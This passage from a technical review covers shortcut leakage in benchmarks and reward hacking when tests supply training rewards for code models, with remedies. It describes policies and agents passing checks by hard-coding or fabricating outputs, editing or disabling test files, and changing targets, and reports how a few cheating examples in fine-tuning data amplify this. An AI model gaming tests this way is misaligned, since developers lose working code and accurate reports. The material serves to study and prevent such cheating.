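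A classifier that receives only the six cues, without the question, measures leakage. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. On the full benchmark the AUC was 0.715, mostly because the true answers contained more negation.

Their filter, Audit-Prune, looks for the question whose two answers differ most in the ways that the classifier relies on. It removes that question, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any question that doesn't push the AUC over the limit. This left 476 questions, and the researchers ran AFLite until it left the same number:

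| How the 476 questions were chosen | AUC from the six cues |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.715 |
| AFLite | 0.603 |
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 |

AFLite removed about half of the leakage, and Audit-Prune removed most of it. But the comparison measures leakage with the same six cues that Audit-Prune is designed to remove, while AFLite removes whatever makes an item predictable. Namjoo and colleagues call the result unsurprising and say that a low AUC "does not certify" a dataset as free of leakage. They cite a study in which a small language model, trained to pick the true answer without seeing the question, scored 83% on this version of TruthfulQA. The model could have known that some statements were false without needing the question, but it could also have used cues outside the six.

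They also trained nine truth classifiers on the full benchmark and on their filtered version, then tested them on 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers sounded like TruthfulQA's true ones. Five of the nine did significantly better after training on the filtered version. One based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 new questions with naturally written answers, none of the nine changed significantly. They did not run this test on data filtered by AFLite.

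Naming a cue lets people argue about whether it should count. The true answer to a question about a popular misconception is often "no", so negation is partly a result of what TruthfulQA asks. Removing those questions could weaken the benchmark in the way Bowman and Dahl describe.

### Trying shortcuts on programming and agent tasks

Programming tasks rarely have answer options to guess from, but a tester can run a shortcut against a task's checks and see whether it passes. The easiest shortcut to try is an agent that does nothing, and Zhong and colleagues screened ImpossibleBench's repair tasks this way. A program that always returns the same answer is almost as easy to try.

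Dropping every task that an agent passes by doing nothing can remove useful tasks. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that doesn't allow one. The agent should refuse, and the test checks that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. If the tester drops all tasks like this, an agent that grants every refund will get a perfect score on the rest. It would be better to pair each refusal with a nearly identical request that the agent should grant, and to give credit only for getting both right. An agent that does nothing and an agent that grants everything would then both score zero.

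A more thorough way to screen tasks is to tell a capable agent to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the task as intended. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Terminal Wrench*, running over 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks from five public command-line benchmarks. An AI judge sorted the attempts into exploits, honest solutions and failures. This identified 395 suspicious tasks, and after more attempts and some checking by hand, the researchers confirmed 331 as exploitable, about 18% of the 1,860. The rate ranged from 13 to 24% across the benchmarks.

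The dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 2,243 of them, the submission passed every test but contained no real logic. Another common kind of exploit fabricated the expected output. In 339, the agent used a far too simple method that happened to pass, much like the greedy rule. The exploits rely on flaws in individual tasks rather than in the software that runs them, so no single repair would fix them all.

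Unlike AFLite, this kind of screen doesn't count a task as bad just because a model can solve it. In the final stage of the study, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, despite instructions to cheat. A filter that removed every task the agent passed would have counted these attempts against the tasks.

But a person or model then has to tell exploits from honest solutions. Bercovich and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.4 does this. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, it caught 82% of exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the agent's actions and their results. Without the reasoning, exploits by Gemini 3.1 Pro became the hardest to detect.

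An exploit-seeking agent also can't show that an honest solution would pass, so a tester should run the reference solution as well.

A tester can often repair a flawed task instead of deleting it, so the benchmark still covers that skill. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed exploits in 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 tasks after a community review and still has 89 tasks. Repairing a task takes more work than deleting it, and the tester has to screen the repaired task again because a new test can have its own flaws.

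### Shortcuts that the screen misses

Many attempts can miss a rare exploit, just as many hidden tests can miss a rare bug. Bercovich and colleagues averaged about 22 attempts per task across their whole study. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of finding a given exploit, all 22 would miss it about 32% of the time. With a 1% chance, all 22 would miss it about 80% of the time. The count of 331 tasks is therefore probably too low, and a task that passed the screen may still be exploitable.

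More attempts don't help if the agent can't find the exploit. SWAG's four simple models could have run for any number of rounds without detecting the clues that BERT found. AFLite, likewise, can detect a shortcut only if a linear classifier can pick it out from the embeddings. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with embeddings from an older and weaker model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on what was left, compared with 62.6% after filtering with its own embeddings. A screen built with an older model may therefore miss exploits that a newer policy can find.

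Testers can estimate what a screen misses by planting exploits and counting how many it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants them for a different purpose, to measure how often agents cheat when they have the chance. Its tasks include a folder that holds the reference solution and the tests, along with a note saying not to explore it. If a screening agent found only six of ten planted exploits, the screen would be weak. Finding all ten would be less informative, because a folder of answers is probably much easier to find than an accidental flaw.

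## What happens when these checks supply the training reward?

When hidden tests decide the reward, training changes the policy according to their results, even though the policy has no access to the tests. A wrong program that happens to pass becomes more likely in later attempts. Over many attempts, the policy can therefore adapt to gaps in the tests.

| Tests | Can the policy read them? | Do their results change the policy? |
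|---|---|---|
| Visible tests that decide the reward | yes | yes |
| Hidden tests that decide the reward | no | yes |
| Hidden tests kept only for measurement | no | no |

Hiding the reward tests stops the policy from copying their expected outputs, but training still optimizes the policy's score on those tests. An independent measurement requires separate tests that are never used for reward.

### One lucky pass in 64 attempts

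Suppose that a policy can't solve a task, and that each wrong program it writes has an independent 2% chance of passing the hidden tests. If it makes 64 attempts, as in Amazon's training recipe, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%.

If the policy meets the same task five times during training, it makes 320 attempts, and the chance rises to 99.8%.

GRPO also gives a passing program a larger advantage when passes are rarer. If one program in 64 passes, the mean reward is about 0.016 and the standard deviation about 0.124, so the passing program gets an advantage of +7.9 and each failing one gets −0.13. In the earlier example, where two programs in eight passed, each passing program got +1.73.

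The 2% chance that a wrong program passes also rises during training, because the reward makes the policy repeat wrong programs that have passed, and copies of them pass the same tests every time. Suppose the policy writes 50 equally common kinds of wrong program and the tests accept one of them, so the false acceptance rate is 2%. If each update doubles the odds of the accepted kind, after six updates it makes up 57% of the policy's programs, and the false acceptance rate on the same tests is also 57%.

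Correct programs can prevent this by outweighing the fake in the training update. If ten correct programs and one fake pass in the same group, all eleven get the same advantage, but the correct ones together have ten times the fake's weight. The danger is greatest on tasks the policy rarely solves, where there are few correct programs to outweigh the fake.

A policy can't build a lookup table from these results because it has no access to the hidden inputs, but it can still find a shortcut that doesn't require them. The three hidden coin tests in the section on mutation testing all expected the answer 3, so a policy that tried returning a few small constants would soon earn full reward. Selecting programs by score can also favor shortcuts without any training, as when SpecBench's search program picked a lookup table over a real compiler.

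### What theory says about reusing hidden data

Statisticians face a similar problem when they check many ideas against one hold-out set and choose each new idea after seeing the earlier results. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much this matters. To estimate the pass rates of M programs to within τ, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2τ²)

test inputs at random. For 100 programs chosen in advance, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, n is about 1,660. Now suppose that the programmer sees a pass or fail after each program and uses it to write the next. A hundred such verdicts can lead to 2^100 different final programs, and covering them all takes about 14,600 inputs.

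Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, present an algorithm that makes a hold-out set last longer. For programs, the visible tests would play the part of the training data and the hidden tests that of the hold-out set. The algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. Calculate the program's pass rate on the visible tests and on the hidden tests.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, return the visible rate.
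3. Otherwise, return the hidden rate with some noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of about 4 points, a program that passes 92% of the visible tests and 91% of the hidden ones receives a reported score of 92%, so the programmer learns almost nothing about the hidden tests. A program that passes 92% of the visible tests but 60% of the hidden ones receives a score near 60%, which uses up one unit of the budget.

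If the data are independent draws from one distribution, all the answers are close to the true rates with high probability. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hold-out set. The budget, which limits how many answers can reveal overfitting, can grow roughly with the square of the hold-out set's size.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that use yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The combined answers score well on the leaderboard but are no better than chance on new questions.

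The Ladder algorithm announces a new score, rounded, only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70%, it announces 70% for a submission that scores 70.6% and 72% for one that scores 72.3%. The best score can rise only a limited number of times, so the contestant learns little from many small changes. For k submissions and n hold-out items, the error in the announced best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the contestant chooses each submission after seeing the earlier announced scores.

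These guarantees carry over badly to training rewards, for several reasons:

- A task may have very few tests. With 320 attempts and 50 tests, the Ladder's expression is about 0.58, an error of 58 percentage points, so its guarantee is practically useless.
- The tests may not be a random sample of the inputs that matter. They might leave out the coins that break the greedy rule, for example.
- A pass rate can be accurate while the program is wrong. An error of 5 points is small for a leaderboard, but a program that fails on 1% of inputs is still incorrect.
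- Training needs differences between attempts. The Ladder gives the same answer to every attempt that doesn't set a new record, and under GRPO a group with equal rewards teaches the policy nothing.

Thresholdout has another problem if the visible tests also supply the training reward. Training then favours programs that pass the visible tests whether or not they pass the hidden ones, and each large disagreement between visible and hidden results uses up some of Thresholdout's budget.

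The theory applies better to choosing among saved versions of a policy. A developer who saves 20 versions during training and picks one by its score on several thousand hidden tasks makes few queries to a large hold-out set. The Ladder could limit how much that choice inflates the selected version's score.

### Training with weaker and stronger tests

He and colleagues checked whether better tests produce a better policy. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems, with the same GRPO set-up and the binary reward. One run took its rewards from TACO's tests and the other from HardTestGen's, which accept fewer wrong programs and reject fewer correct ones.

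For each run, they took the version with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps and scored it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. In the table, pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts, and pass@10 is the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts. The last three rows come from a separate experiment, in which they sorted 4,989 of the model's own solutions with HardTestGen's tests and then fine-tuned the model on them.

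| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTestGen's tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions that failed | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Fine-tuning on a random mixture | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions that passed | 36.00% | 60.00% |

The difference is clearest in pass@10, where the policy trained with HardTestGen's tests solved 68 problems and the one trained with TACO's solved 60. The gain in pass@1 over no training is about one problem.

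Differences of a point or two in pass@1 may be noise. Fine-tuning on the random mixture gave a lower pass@1 than fine-tuning only on failures, which would be odd if the tests were useful and the measurement precise. Because He and colleagues did only one reinforcement learning run for each set of tests, they can't show how much the results would vary between runs. Their comparison also can't separate the benefit of accepting fewer wrong programs from that of rejecting fewer correct ones.

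Shi and colleagues come closer to separating them. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train the same small model on problems whose tests included inputs that CodeHacker had found. With those inputs, the tests accepted far fewer wrong programs and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, the resulting policy did consistently better than one trained on the standard data. With five attempts per problem, it did better at every level of difficulty.

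They conclude that training on these inputs "fosters genuine algorithmic reasoning capabilities". The new problems make it unlikely that the policy had only adapted to its training tests, but a simpler explanation for the gain is that fewer wrong programs earned reward. Neither experiment reports how the false acceptance rate changed during training, so we can't tell whether the policies were learning to exploit the remaining gaps.

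### Rewarding a single visible test

A much weaker reward can ruin a policy within 120 training steps. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 574 short Python tasks from MBPP. Each prompt included one of the task's tests, and the policy earned 1 for passing it, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. The other tests were hidden and did not affect the reward.

They ran this training with ten random seeds, and then gave each policy 60 new tasks:

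| End state, as the researchers label it | Seeds | Tasks on which the visible test passed | Tasks on which all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90 to 100% | 1 of 60 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | none |
| Alive and honest | 1 | 8% | none |

The percentages are shares of tasks, so a program that passed only some of a task's hidden tests doesn't count in the last column. Even so, the seven hacking policies earned close to the maximum reward while fully solving only one task in 60. In other runs, which added a penalty for apparent cheating, the same model passed all the tests on up to 45% of the tasks, so it could solve many of them.

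The label "alive and honest" is generous. Jiang and colleagues apply it when a policy passes the visible test on at least 5% of tasks and the visible-hidden gap is at most 30 points, and they say it doesn't mean the programs are honest. This policy passed the visible test on five tasks and fully solved none. Its gap was small only because it rarely passed at all.

The small penalty for code length may have had a large effect. Suppose all eight programs in a group pass the visible test. Four are real solutions of 300 characters, which receive a reward of 0.991, and four special-case the test in 50 characters, which receive 0.9985. The difference is less than one hundredth of a point, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the special-cased programs get an advantage of about +1 and the real ones about −1. Training therefore reinforces the special-cased programs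 over the real ones, whereas the fake and correct programs in the first section's example were reinforced equally. Jiang and colleagues did not run the same experiment without the penalty, so how much it contributed is unknown.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems with no penalty for cheating. An AI judge classified between 82 and 93% of the programs that passed the visible tests as cheating. (Their tables give both 85.1% and 93.4% for one of the settings.) These runs are weaker evidence about what a reward does by itself, because the prompt told the model that recognising the example inputs and printing their answers counted as success. Removing that permission from the untrained model's prompt reduced the share of attempts that took a shortcut from 22% to 0.9%.

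### A few cheating examples before training

Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues studied the effect of including a few cheating solutions in that fine-tuning data.

The Countdown-Code environment gives the policy some numbers and a target, and the policy must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For 3, 7 and 10 with a target of 31, one answer is 3 × 7 + 10. The policy receives a solution file and a test file and can change both. It can cheat by changing the target to 20 and submitting 3 + 7 + 10, or by making the test always return true. During training, the policy receives a reward for passing the test and a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately check the expression against the original numbers and target, but never use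 that result in training.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini had sometimes edited the test when it couldn't find an answer, so about 190 of the solutions (1.2%) were cheats.

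The models still almost never cheated after this fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely output. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

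Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Three small models generally started cheating sooner when the share was larger. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate reached about 80% with all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B's rate levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and at 45 to 52% with the larger shares.

The share of cheating solutions in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated far more after training on 100 cheats among 2,000 solutions than after training on 190 among 15,600, though the amount of honest data also differed.

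The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target.

The cheating also spread to other programming tasks, in a different form. On HumanEval, a small AI judge labelled 3% of the original Qwen2.5-7B's passing programs as cheating, compared with 38% after both stages of training. Most of the labelled programs hard-coded answers to the visible tests. The judge is imperfect, but its errors would have to differ greatly between the two models to explain this increase.

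### Removing the cheats or penalizing them

Khalifa and colleagues got the best results by removing cheating solutions from the data before fine-tuning, using the correct check instead of the editable test to find them. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy.

They also tried subtracting a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of a program that cheated successfully. This kept cheating below 20% and let honest performance recover. Warnings in the prompt reduced cheating faster, but with the stricter warning the model stopped solving problems altogether.

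A penalty can work at these sizes because GRPO compares attempts within a group. If four programs solve the problem honestly and four cheat, p = 0.25 gives rewards of 1 and 0.75, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A larger penalty would give the same advantages. But if four cheat and four fail honestly, the rewards are 0.75 and 0, so the cheats get +1 and the honest failures −1. Any penalty below 1 therefore still teaches the policy to cheat on problems it can't solve.

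Both remedies require recognising cheats. In Countdown-Code, a program that doesn't solve the problem can pass only by changing a file it should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect cheating. Making the test file read-only and restoring the original numbers before scoring would block these cheats altogether. Neither measure would catch the greedy coin program, which changes only the solution. For ordinary programming tasks, filtering the data also requires a better test suite than the one that let the cheats through.

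### Dropping tasks with unreliable tests

A developer can leave tasks with poor tests out of training. This is especially relevant to code optimization, where faster programs earn more reward. A wrong program that skips part of the work can be very fast, so if the tests accept it, it may earn more than any correct one.

A rule might drop a task if its tests accept more than 5% of wrong programs or reject too many correct ones. This removes the worst tests, but a task at the 5% limit can still give the policy many false rewards if the policy can't yet solve it. If the policy makes 64 independent attempts and all are wrong, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes.

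The developer also needs enough wrong programs to measure how often the tests accept one. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 5%, the tests must reject all of 59 randomly chosen wrong programs. With only ten programs, accepting one gives a measured rate of 10%, and tests with a true rate of 2% would accept at least one 18% of the time. With so few programs, the developer will therefore either discard many good tasks or keep many bad ones, depending on how strict the rule is.

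Coverage can shrink even earlier. HardTestGen needs human-written solutions to produce expected outputs, and He et al. had them for only 68% of the problems they collected. They dropped the rest before measuring any tests.

Further losses would probably be greatest among hard tasks. With HardTestGen's tests, 95% of the accepted programs from the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model were correct on the easiest problems, but only 56% were correct on the hardest, partly because the model solves fewer of those. If a rule removes more of the hard tasks, the policy gets less training in the skills that are difficult to test. Repairing the tests would preserve that training but take more work for each task.

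### Ways to make the reward tests last longer

The easiest precaution is to return less information about the test results. Separate results for 50 tests can carry up to 50 bits, a pass rate at most 5.7 bits, and a single pass or fail at most one. In Kiele and colleagues' mutation experiment, detailed feedback on failures removed most of the protection that came from hiding the tests, though that experiment involved no training. A single pass or fail also gives a policy that isn't gaming the tests less to learn from. If all its attempts at a hard task fail, the ones that were nearly right get no credit.

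A program that is wrong on 7.5% of inputs has about a 2% chance of passing 50 random tests. If the tests are fixed, a program that passes by luck earns full reward every time the policy repeats it. Drawing 50 new inputs each time makes this unlikely, because every copy again has only about a 2% chance of passing. New inputs help less with rarer faults, since a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would still earn the reward about 61% of the time.

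Drawing the new inputs once for each group of attempts is better than drawing them separately for each attempt. Otherwise, two identical programs in the same group could get different rewards by luck, and training would favour one for no reason. The tester also needs a generator and a reference solution that is fast enough to run throughout training. If the generator never produces coins like 1, 3 and 4, new draws won't expose the greedy rule. None of the training experiments above compares new inputs with fixed ones, so the case for new inputs rests on this kind of calculation.

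A developer can also refresh the suite by finding inputs that break programs that currently earn reward and adding them to the tests. Unlike new draws from the same generator, this can reach kinds of input that the original tests never covered. Shi and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding inputs that broke known wrong submissions before training began, but they did not keep attacking the policy's own programs as it learned. Doing so would take more computation, and even their best attacker missed many faults, so some faulty programs would still earn reward.

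A second test suite kept out of the reward has the most direct experimental support, but as a way to detect the problem rather than prevent it. In two studies, training would have looked successful from the reward alone. Jiang and colleagues' hidden tests showed that policies with nearly perfect rewards solved almost nothing, and Khalifa and colleagues' separate check revealed the cheating in Countdown-Code.

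The second suite should include kinds of input that the first one lacks, or it will miss the same faults. It also becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose between training runs, because its results then affect which policy they keep. A developer could use one hidden suite for those choices and save another for a single final measurement.
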